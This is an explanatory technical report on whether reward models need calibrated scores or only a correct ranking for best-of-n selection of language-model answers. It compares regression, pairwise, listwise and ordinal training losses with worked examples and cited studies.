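# Do reward models need calibrated scores, or only a correct ranking, to pick the best of many AI outputs?

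## What does it mean for a reward model to choose the best of many answers?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-judged reply, and because having people read every reply would be too slow and expensive. The usual way to build one, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to take an existing language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number instead of text, and train the result on human judgements of answers.

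A reward model's score is a proxy for what its builders care about but cannot measure directly at scale, which this report calls true quality. For a maths problem, true quality may be correctness, and for an essay, it may be the verdict a careful reader would reach after some thought. Scores can differ from true quality in several ways, some much more harmful than others.

A language model generates text by drawing each next fragment from a probability distribution, so giving it the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers. For any one prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible answers. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Some of a policy's answers are better than others, often by a lot, and developers can use a reward model to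 take advantage of this variation.

### Two uses for a score

The simpler use is best-of-n, in which the system samples n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. For a prompt x, sampled answers y₁ to yₙ and a reward model r, best-of-n returns the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ). This doesn't change the policy, and all the extra computation happens when the system answers. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend more computation on each query, often use related techniques.

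The other use changes the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm uses the numerical value of each score to calculate the update, whereas best-of-n only compares the scores with each other.

A made-up example shows why the difference could matter. Suppose a policy produces four answers to one prompt, each with a true quality between 0 and 1, and two reward models score them.

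| Answer | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −40 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7,000 | 0.74 |

Best-of-4 with Scorer A returns answer 4, the best one, even though Scorer A's numbers are absurd as estimates of quality. Scorer B's numbers are much closer to the truth, off by 0.09 on average and never by more than 0.17, but best-of-4 with Scorer B returns answer 3 and loses a third of the available quality.

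Scorer A is order-correct, meaning it ranks every pair of answers to the same prompt by true quality. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly. Four answers make six pairs. Scorer A orders all six correctly and Scorer B, which swaps the top two answers, orders five correctly, so their accuracies are 100% and 83%. Most benchmarks for reward models report some version of this figure. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it formally in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and count a tied score as an error whenever the two answers differ in quality. They also warn that the figure depends on which pairs are included. Accuracy on a benchmark's answers can mislead if the policy in use writes rather different ones.

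A monotone transformation is any change to the scores that keeps their order, such as doubling every score, adding ten to each, or cubing them. Squaring is not one if some scores are negative. It would turn Scorer A's −40 into 1,600 and lift the worst answer above answers 2 and 3. A reward model is order-correct if its scores within each prompt are a monotone transformation of true quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) defines a stricter condition called "order consistency". It also covers pairs of answers to different prompts, so the same increasing function must relate score to quality across all prompts.

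### Order, gaps and level

A score can get the sizes of the gaps between answers right, as well as their order within a prompt. In the table, answer 4 beats answer 3 by 0.3 and answer 3 beats answer 2 by 0.1, so the first gap is three times the second, whereas Scorer A's gaps are 6,994 and 1. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on which answer wins each pair, not by how much.

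Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with a quantity they call reward variance: the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers the policy is likely to produce. Multiply every score by c and the variance grows by c², while accuracy does not move. Two reward models can both be order-correct even though one separates good answers clearly from bad ones and the other bunches them all within a hair of each other. (Comparing variances across reward models only makes sense after putting them on a common scale, which Razin and colleagues do in their experiments.)

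The absolute level of the scores matters when someone compares answers to different prompts. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt preserves the order of its answers and the gaps between them, but every answer to that prompt then outscores the answers to other prompts.

Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the top-scoring answer to each prompt keeps one answer per prompt, while taking the five top-scoring answers overall keeps two answers to the third prompt, scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, whose best answer scores 0.6. People who build training sets by filtering answers often face this choice, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that selecting overall can over-represent easy prompts.

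*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the level of the scores matters in practice. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with four answers each that annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across all prompts, it kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of some separately generated answers to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change the order within any prompt, so best-of-n would still return the same answers. But the average rating of the selected set fell for all six main reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. Random selection would have given an average of 2.83, and the unaltered scores gave 3.20 to 3.33, so the model with the largest drop lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

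A second experiment of theirs supports the same conclusion. They trained matched reward models that differed in whether the training target included each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model trained without the averages ranked answers within a prompt slightly better, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.761 against 0.753, but the set of answers it selected was rated 0.118 points lower. Although neither difference is large, this is a clear example of a model ranking answers within a prompt better while selecting a worse set.

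Most reward models learn from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If all the comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, the data don't determine how high that prompt's scores should be, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the differences unchanged.

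### Two senses of "calibrated"

A reward model is calibrated if the answers it gives a particular score have an average true quality equal to that score. For example, the answers it scores at 0.7 should have an average true quality of 0.7. Scorer A is about as poorly calibrated as a scorer can be.

Calibration does not guarantee a correct order, though. The four answers in the table have an average quality of 0.55, so a scorer that gave each of them 0.55 would be calibrated on those answers but no help in choosing between them. More realistically, because calibration concerns averages over many answers, a reward model can be calibrated across thousands of prompts and still swap the top two answers to this one. So neither calibration nor order-correctness guarantees the other. A reward model that predicted the true quality of every answer exactly would have both, but no such model exists for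 essays or advice.

The literature also uses "calibrated" in a second sense, to describe predicted preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The preference probabilities are calibrated if people prefer that answer in about 73% of such cases, and if predictions for other score differences match people's preferences too. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests this with expected calibration error, a standard measure that sorts predictions into bins by probability and compares each bin's average prediction with how often the predicted outcome occurred.

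*WildReward* (2026) reports an average discrepancy of under 3% for a reward model trained on feedback from ordinary user conversations. It fitted a curve from score gaps to confidence on half of the data, then measured the error on the other half. The result is therefore good evidence that bigger gaps go with more reliable verdicts, but weaker evidence that the raw scores were already probabilities.

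The same change to the scores can break one sense of calibration and not the other. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves its preference probabilities unchanged but makes the scores meaningless at face value. Doubling the scores turns a predicted 73% into 88%, so probabilities that were calibrated no longer are, but the order of the answers stays the same. Sun and colleagues compare this to classification, where engineers use neural networks that pick the right label but are overconfident about it. They suggest that getting the probabilities right as well is potentially a harder problem than getting the order right.

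### Why it would be convenient if order were enough

People can rank two answers more easily than they can score them, because ranking requires no shared scale. To rate an answer 4 out of 5, an annotator has to apply the same standard from day to day, and the same one as other annotators. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, rating scales vary between people and within one person from day to day.

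Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 participants. Some gave numbers, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger or better one. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that both groups could be marked the same way. When judging distances between cities, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for those who gave numbers. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, though the gap was small for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), which had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement between participants. Comparing was also quicker in a task about spelling mistakes, with a median time of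 144 seconds against 525.

This result is slightly surprising, because anyone with two ratings can work out a comparison from them, so ratings should contain at least as much information. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare items by rating each one and subtracting. But each comparison yields only one bit, while a rating can yield more. They advise preferring comparisons when the noise in them is low enough to make up for that, which one has to check for each task.

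None of those tasks involved answers from a language model, and neither did *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study with an unusually tidy design. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, five experts to each category of painting, and the same experts both rated and compared the same works. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. There were far more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage persisted in control experiments with equal numbers of judgements. However, the comparisons gave a ranking only in arbitrary units, which couldn't show whether a good landscape was better than a good flower painting. Zhao and colleagues had to use ratings on which the experts closely agreed to fix what a 2 or a 4 meant.

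Lambert describes training reward models on rankings as common practice among language model developers, with ratings often kept only as side information. Even when annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on an eight-point scale, developers have often reduced this to a win or loss before training. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. If reward models needed to learn the gaps between scores and their absolute levels, much of this money would have been spent on data that never recorded them.

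Ratings and comparisons do not always measure the same quality. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score pairs of answers side by side from 1 to 7, then checked the implied winners against ratings of the same answers given one at a time. The two were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The suggested explanation is that people attend to different features of an answer when they see it beside another. So "true quality" may depend somewhat on how people are asked, and a reward model that ranks answers correctly under one method might not under the other.

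Sun and colleagues argue that because a reward model's purpose is to find good answers, it is enough for it to learn true quality up to a monotone transformation, which preserves the ranking. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still be poor for training a model with reinforcement learning. Both may be right, because the claims concern different uses of the score. The question is whether picking the best of many answers requires calibrated scores or only a correct ranking, and whether this changes when the ranking contains mistakes, as every real reward model's does.

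## How do regression, pairwise ranking and ordinal regression train a reward model?

How developers train a reward model determines what its scores mean. Training uses a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong the model's scores are on an example. An algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each score changes, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. If some property of the scores can change without changing the loss, the model can't learn that property from the training data.

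*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) divides ranking methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise, according to whether the loss is computed on one item, two items or a whole list. The paper is about search engines, where many of these losses come from. A search query corresponds to a prompt, and the returned documents correspond to the answers.

### Squared error on ratings

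The simplest pointwise method is regression. An annotator gives an answer y a rating q, and the loss is

(r(x, y) − q)²

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with regression on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Squared error is smallest when the score equals the average rating annotators would give, so an answer that half of them would rate 3 and half 4 should score 3.5. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores therefore become calibrated to the ratings. The loss determines the order of the answers, the gaps between their scores and the overall level of scores for each prompt.

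The drawback is that regression treats ratings as measurements on an evenly spaced scale. *Predicting Long-Term Self-Rated Health in Small Areas Using Ordinal Regression and Microsimulation* (2026) gives an example from health surveys, where it isn't clear what a prediction of 1.33 represents if "Good" is 1 and "Fair" is 2. Squared error also treats the step from three to four stars as equal to the step from four to five, although the paper notes that someone rating films may feel the second step is much larger.

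Ratings are also coarse. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate answers and also compare them in pairs. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. Regression on those ratings trains the model to give both answers the same score.

Accurate scores help with ranking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted preferences. This is because the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), has a slope of at most 1/4. If two scores are each off by at most 0.1, their difference is off by at most 0.2, and the predicted preference probability by at most 0.05. But when two answers are close in quality, a small error can move the predicted probability across 50% and reverse their order, as happened with Scorer B's top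 two answers in the earlier example.

### Losses on pairs

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced a pairwise method called RankNet and tested it on a commercial search engine's data, with 17,004 queries and up to 1,000 documents for each. Since a search engine only has to order the documents for one query, they built the loss from differences between scores. Let d be the first document's score minus the second's, and P the target probability that the first should rank higher. The RankNet loss is

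log(1 + eᵈ) − P·d

If the first document should certainly rank higher, P is 1 and the loss simplifies to −log σ(d).

This is also the standard loss for reward models, where it usually goes by the name of Bradley-Terry. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert shows that writing each strength as eʳ turns this share into σ(d). For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is therefore

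−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward r(x, y) changes no predicted preference. Burges and colleagues considered this freedom an advantage because the network doesn't have to learn something that the ranking never uses.

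A trained model still gives each prompt's answers some overall score level, since the same network scores the answers to every prompt. But that level comes from the network's initial parameters and how it generalises, and the annotators' judgments don't directly constrain it.

Comparing answers to different prompts would add that constraint, leaving a single constant for the whole dataset if the comparisons link all the prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason. Two answers that one model gives to the same prompt are often close in quality, so annotators struggle to tell which is better. In a calculation that assumes normally distributed quality, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and 77.8% if the spread of quality doubles. Mixing prompts increases the differences in quality, which should make the labels more reliable. This assumes that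 people can sensibly compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a legal summary.

A hinge loss constrains the scores even less than Bradley-Terry does. Its usual form is

max(0, 1 − d)

The loss is zero once the chosen answer scores at least 1 point higher than the rejected one, so leads of 2 and 200 both give zero loss. The size of the required lead matters only if something, such as a penalty on large parameters, limits the size of the scores. Otherwise, multiplying every score by ten turns a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 1 without changing the ranking.

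### One pair under three losses

Suppose annotators rate answer A at 4 and answer B at 2, and also prefer A when they compare the two. The table shows the negative gradient of each loss with respect to the two scores. A positive number means that training raises the score.

With squared error, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each score is 2(q − r). With Bradley-Terry, it is 1 − σ(d) for A's score and −(1 − σ(d)) for B's.

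| Current scores (A, B) | Squared error (A, B) | Bradley-Terry (A, B) | Hinge (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | +8, +2 | +0.73, −0.73 | +1, −1 |
| 4, 2 | 0, 0 | +0.12, −0.12 | 0, 0 |
| 14, 12 | −20, −20 | +0.12, −0.12 | 0, 0 |
| 10, 2 | −12, 0 | +0.0003, −0.0003 | 0, 0 |

In the first row, A and B are scored in the wrong order, and all three losses correct this. Squared error raises B's score as well as A's, because B's score of 1 is below its rating of 2. Bradley-Terry lowers B's score, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

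In the second row, the scores match the ratings, so squared error leaves them unchanged. Bradley-Terry still widens the gap between them, because a wider gap always makes a single observed win more probable. Adding ten to both scores, as in the third row, does not change either pairwise loss. In the last row, the gap is 8, but the ratings imply 2. Squared error lowers A's score, while Bradley-Terry still widens the gap by a negligible amount.

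The size of the parameter update also depends on which two answers are compared. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the Bradley-Terry gradient into the prediction error, |σ(d) − 1|, and a term that depends on the distance between the network's representations of the two answers. If the representations are similar, the push up on one answer's score and the push down on the other's nearly cancel. A pair that differs only in a subtle mistake can therefore produce a smaller update than a pair with obvious differences in style, even if the model is equally wrong about both.

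### Losses on whole lists

Cao, Qin and colleagues objected in *Learning to Rank* (2007) that pairwise methods overlook the fact that ranking is a task about lists. Both their alternative, ListNet, and the later ListMLE of Xia and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Plackett-Luce draws the first-place item from the full list with probability proportional to eʳ, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining items until all are ranked.

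For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first wins with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.67. The second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the complete ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

ListMLE minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotators' ranking. ListNet converts target scores and the model's scores into two sets of probabilities over rankings, then minimises the cross-entropy between them, a standard measure of mismatch. Because ten answers have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, Cao and colleagues also define a simpler "top one" version that uses only each answer's probability of coming first.

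ListMLE needs only the correct order of the answers, and widening the gaps between the model's scores in the right direction always reduces its loss. ListNet's loss is smallest when those gaps equal the gaps between the target scores, and it rises if the model separates the answers further. Xia and colleagues count this as a fault, because ListNet can penalise a correct ranking when the model is too confident in it. But a developer who trusted the target gaps and wanted the model to learn them would benefit.

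Neither loss determines the absolute level of a prompt's scores. Adding the same constant to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of each Plackett-Luce fraction by the same amount, so the fraction and the loss don't change.

### Ordinal regression on a single answer

A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 3, but the numbers don't show how much higher. Ordinal regression uses the order of the categories and estimates their spacing from the data. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for using the method in research on how people use computers, treats a rating as the result of two steps. A person first has an internal impression that can vary continuously, then reports the category it falls into.

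The model learns a score s for each answer, along with a set of ordered thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … that mark where one category ends and the next begins. The most common version, the ordered logit model, assumes that

P(rating is k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − s)

The probability of each category is the difference between two neighbouring values. Suppose the categories are bad, normal and good, with thresholds at −1 and 2. An answer with a score of 1 then has a 12% chance of a "bad" rating, 61% of "normal" and 27% of "good". Training minimises the negative log probability of the annotator's rating. It adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, so if annotators reserve the top rating for exceptional answers, the top threshold moves up.

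*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes an all-threshold loss, which needs no model of the rating probabilities. It applies a pairwise-style penalty, −log σ(u), at every threshold, where u is how far the score lies on the correct side (negative if it is on the wrong side). A "good" answer that scores below both thresholds gets two large penalties, so bigger mistakes are penalized more.

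Ordinal regression on ratings makes scores comparable between prompts because all the prompts share the same thresholds. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged only if the thresholds shift by the same amount, so the whole dataset has one free constant. The scores are not ratings, but the category probabilities give an expected rating.

Burges and colleagues considered this approach for search and rejected it as "an unnecessarily hard problem". Search users see only the order of the results, so the thresholds would not affect what they see. The same objection applies to best-of-n, but it is weaker if the system must also decide whether the best answer is good enough to show. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores make it hard to set a trustworthy cut-off for acceptable answers.

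That paper's own model predicts a probability distribution over ordered ratings for each answer but learns from pairs. Its basic loss increases the probability that the chosen answer is rated above the rejected one. This moves chosen answers towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even if both are good. To give the ratings an absolute meaning, the researchers labelled some answers "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the model to keep those answers' ratings within the matching part of the scale.

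### Ordinal regression on the strength of a preference

Annotators who compare two answers can often say how strongly they prefer one. Those working for Wang and colleagues rated their preferred answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and could not call a tie. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training ignores the strength of the preference. Developers have tried three ways of including it, all of which use numbers set by hand.

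One way to account for the strength of a preference is to subtract a margin m from the score difference d, giving a loss of −log σ(d − m). Afsharrad and colleagues trace this to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, whose developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference. With a margin of 3, training pushes the two scores apart as strongly at a difference of 4 as the ordinary loss would at a difference of 1.

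Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by 1, 2 or 3, which they compare to sampling the stronger preferences more often. Scaling makes a pair count for more in training but doesn't set a particular gap between its two scores.

Soft labels do set one. They replace certainty that the chosen answer is better with a probability p, and the loss becomes

−p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log σ(−d)

This is smallest when σ(d) equals p, so a developer who picks the probabilities in effect picks the gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues give example probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

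Afsharrad and colleagues criticise all three methods for having no model of how people choose between "better" and "much better", and for needing new settings whenever the scale changes. They apply ordinal regression to the score difference instead. Six thresholds divide the possible values of d into seven intervals, from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better". In the ordered-logit version, the probability of a level is

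σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

Suppose the "slightly better" interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5. For a pair with that label, the loss is smallest when the score gap d is 1, the middle of the interval. If the gap is larger, training pushes the two scores closer together, which Bradley-Terry never does for a pair in the right order. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so widening the gap always reduces the loss for pairs with that label. The all-threshold version adds up the penalties for all six thresholds, as it does for single ratings.

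If swapping the order of answers A and B doesn't change how likely people are to rate A slightly better than B, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero. Imposing this symmetry reduces the number of threshold parameters from six to three.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already falls in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 reduces the loss. There is therefore no best finite solution, so they add a penalty on large thresholds. The size of the gaps depends partly on how heavy a penalty the developer chooses. Bradley-Terry also has no best finite solution when a model orders every training pair correctly.

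Learning thresholds during training seems to capture some information about preference strength. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordered-logit model with symmetric thresholds predicted the strength level annotators chose to within one step 72.5% of the time. Models trained with the older methods, with thresholds added afterwards, did so less than half the time. But the new losses still use only score differences, so adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the loss unchanged, however carefully annotators describe their preferences.

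### The argument for learning only the order

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs any of this information about gaps. Their order-consistency condition says that for any two prompt-answer combinations, with true qualities r₁ and r₂ and learned scores r̂₁ and r̂₂,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

The reward model must score the better of two outputs higher, so any strictly increasing function of true quality will work. Bradley-Terry training also teaches the model to estimate the probability of each preference, but selecting the best output doesn't use that probability.

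Developers can't observe the true order of the outputs, only annotators' judgments, which are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are right at least half the time and do better as the difference in quality grows. If they are right more than half the time on every pair, the ordering that agrees with them most often is the true one. With enough data, a developer can therefore train for agreement with the annotators without estimating how likely they are to prefer one output over another.

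Their formal guarantee for imperfect models is much more restrictive. With both error parameters set to 0.05, it guarantees a correct order for 75% of pairs, minus an allowance for pairs on which annotators are unreliable, but only if the model agrees with 99.75% of the annotators' verdicts. No model can predict random mistakes, so the annotators would have to be almost perfect. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength before data cleaning, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The simpler majority argument better supports learning order alone.

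If a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues split each pair of answers, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single answer. The score is the classifier's logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of winning. Because the classifier doesn't need pairs, developers can use off-the-shelf methods such as decision trees.

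The classifier learns how often an answer would beat a random opponent, so its scores are on a different scale from Bradley-Terry scores. For example, suppose four answers have true Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and their opponents score 0 or 4 with equal probability. The classifier's ideal logits are then −1.05, 0, 1.05 and 2.74, which keep the order of the answers but not their even spacing.

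The order stays correct because all four answers face the same mix of opponents. If developers matched good answers mainly against other good ones, a mediocre answer with easier opponents could win more often and score higher than the good ones. The same can happen across prompts, because an answer that competes only with terrible ones will usually win. So when annotators compare answers only within a prompt, the classifier can order the answers to each prompt correctly and still fail the full order-consistency condition.

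### Why Bradley-Terry still learns gaps

Although Bradley-Terry training uses only wins and losses, it is not a purely ordinal method. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising its loss is equivalent to matching the model's predicted preference rates to the actual rates as closely as possible, on average over the pairs in the data. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a share w of people prefer the first answer, the ideal score gap is

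d = log(w/(1 − w))

This gives gaps of 0.41, 2.20 and 4.60 when 60%, 90% and 99% of people prefer the first answer. A purely ordinal method would learn only that the first answer is better in each case. Bradley-Terry infers the gap from how often people disagree, but disagreement may not show how much better an answer really is.

The inference depends on an assumption about why annotators disagree. In Sun and colleagues' account, each answer has a fixed quality, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Thurstone's older model uses a normal distribution instead. With its standard scale, the same three percentages give gaps of 0.25, 1.28 and 2.33. The gaps are in the same order under both models, but the largest is about 11 times the smallest under Bradley-Terry and about 9 times under Thurstone.

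Large gaps are also hard to estimate. Raising w from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the Bradley-Terry gap, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 98.8% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 90%, the scores can't match all three figures, and how closely they match each one depends on how often each pair appears in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developers sampled for comparison.

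A good fit doesn't guarantee that the score gaps measure quality either. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate distributions. Developers can arrange this by generating the chosen answers with a strong model and the rejected ones with a weak model. The learned score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing the answer to the weak model's. This ratio could reflect quality, but it could also reflect a difference in style between the two models.

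Reward-model datasets rarely measure disagreement about a particular pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. A typical reward-model dataset compares each answer only once. When a pair has a single verdict, widening the gap between its two scores always lowers the training loss, so finite gaps have to come from conflicting verdicts on other pairs that the network represents similarly.

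Data cleaning can remove those conflicts. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. The remaining labels were more reliable about which answer people preferred, but the cleaning also removed many of the pairs that could have trained a Bradley-Terry model to give two answers similar scores.

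## Why does best-of-n selection depend only on the order of the scores?

Best-of-n uses the scores only to find the highest-scoring answer. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score doesn't change which answer that is, because such a function always gives a larger output for a larger input. The function can differ between prompts, since best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

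*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) states as a lemma that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and applies this to calibration. A common way to calibrate a scorer is to collect answers of known quality and fit an increasing curve from scores to quality. This can make the scores better estimates of quality, but best-of-n will return the same answers as before because an increasing curve keeps the scores in the same order.

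Landesberg also tried this on five judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to do the same job as a trained reward model, scoring answers. The judges scored answers to 500 prompts, and Landesberg recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. Across all prompts, the correlation between scores and reference quality rose by about 23% on average. But "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves, fell by 0.3 percentage points. Recovery probably changed only because an isotonic curve can be flat in places, which turns nearby scores into ties.

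Recalibration can change which answer is chosen if it uses information besides the score. When Landesberg added answer length as an input, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the share of pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties, but not reliably in favour of the better answer.

### Why an order-correct reward model is optimal

Suppose a reward model is order-correct. In any sample of n answers, the one with the highest score also has the highest true quality, so best-of-n returns the best answer in the sample. No other reward model can do better on that sample, because it has to pick from the same n answers. This is true of every sample the policy could produce, so it is also true on average. If q is true quality and r′ is any other reward model,

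E[q(answer chosen by r)] = E[max(q(y₁), …, q(yₙ))] ≥ E[q(answer chosen by r′)]

This is Proposition 1 in an appendix by Razin and colleagues, and it holds for every policy and every n. They include it to contrast with their result on reinforcement learning.

When n is 2 or more, a reward model also has to be order-correct on the answers the policy can write to be optimal. Suppose it scores a worse answer b above a better answer a. Some samples will contain both a and b and no other answers, and the system will return b from those samples.

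The "optimal" answer is only the best of those the policy produced. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, sampled 16 answers from GPT-5.2 to each of 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. On 57% of the problems, all 16 answers were wrong, so even a perfect reward model could not have selected a correct one. Their selection method chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available on only about 1% of the problems.

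### A formula with no scores in it

We can also calculate how good the chosen answer will be on average. An answer's score quantile, u, is the share of the policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at quantile u.

If no two answers tie, a random answer's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below u with probability u. The highest of n independent samples is below u only if all of them are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the chosen answer's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging quality with that density gives the value of best-of-n:

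V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build their analysis in *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they call standard. The scores affect V(n) only through the quantiles, and a monotone transformation leaves every answer at the same quantile. The identity also lets someone who has scored one large pool of answers of known quality estimate V(n) for every n up to the size of the pool, without sampling again.

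The density gives the weight on each quantile. With one sample it is 1 everywhere, so V(1) is the policy's average quality. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top quantiles. With 64 samples, the chosen answer has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of scores.

The simplest case is Q(u) = u, which describes an order-correct reward model and a policy whose answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1. The integral is then

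V(n) = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ du = n/(n + 1)

The table compares this with two other policies, again with perfect ordering. In the first, quality is the square of the quantile, so good answers are rarer, and V(n) is n/(n + 2). In the second, a fifth of the answers are correct and have quality 1, and the rest have quality 0. V(n) is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, the chance that at least one sample is correct.

| Samples (n) | Quality spread evenly | Good answers rarer | One answer in five correct |
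|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

So the gaps in true quality do affect how much best-of-n gains, although the gaps between scores don't.

The fraction n/(n + 1) is also the win rate of a perfect selector against one fresh sample from the same policy. If we draw all n + 1 answers at once and set one aside as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent is therefore the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise the selector's choice beats it. The two numbers agree because an answer at quantile u beats a random answer with probability u. So if quality means the chance of beating a random answer, Q(u) = u for any policy without ties.

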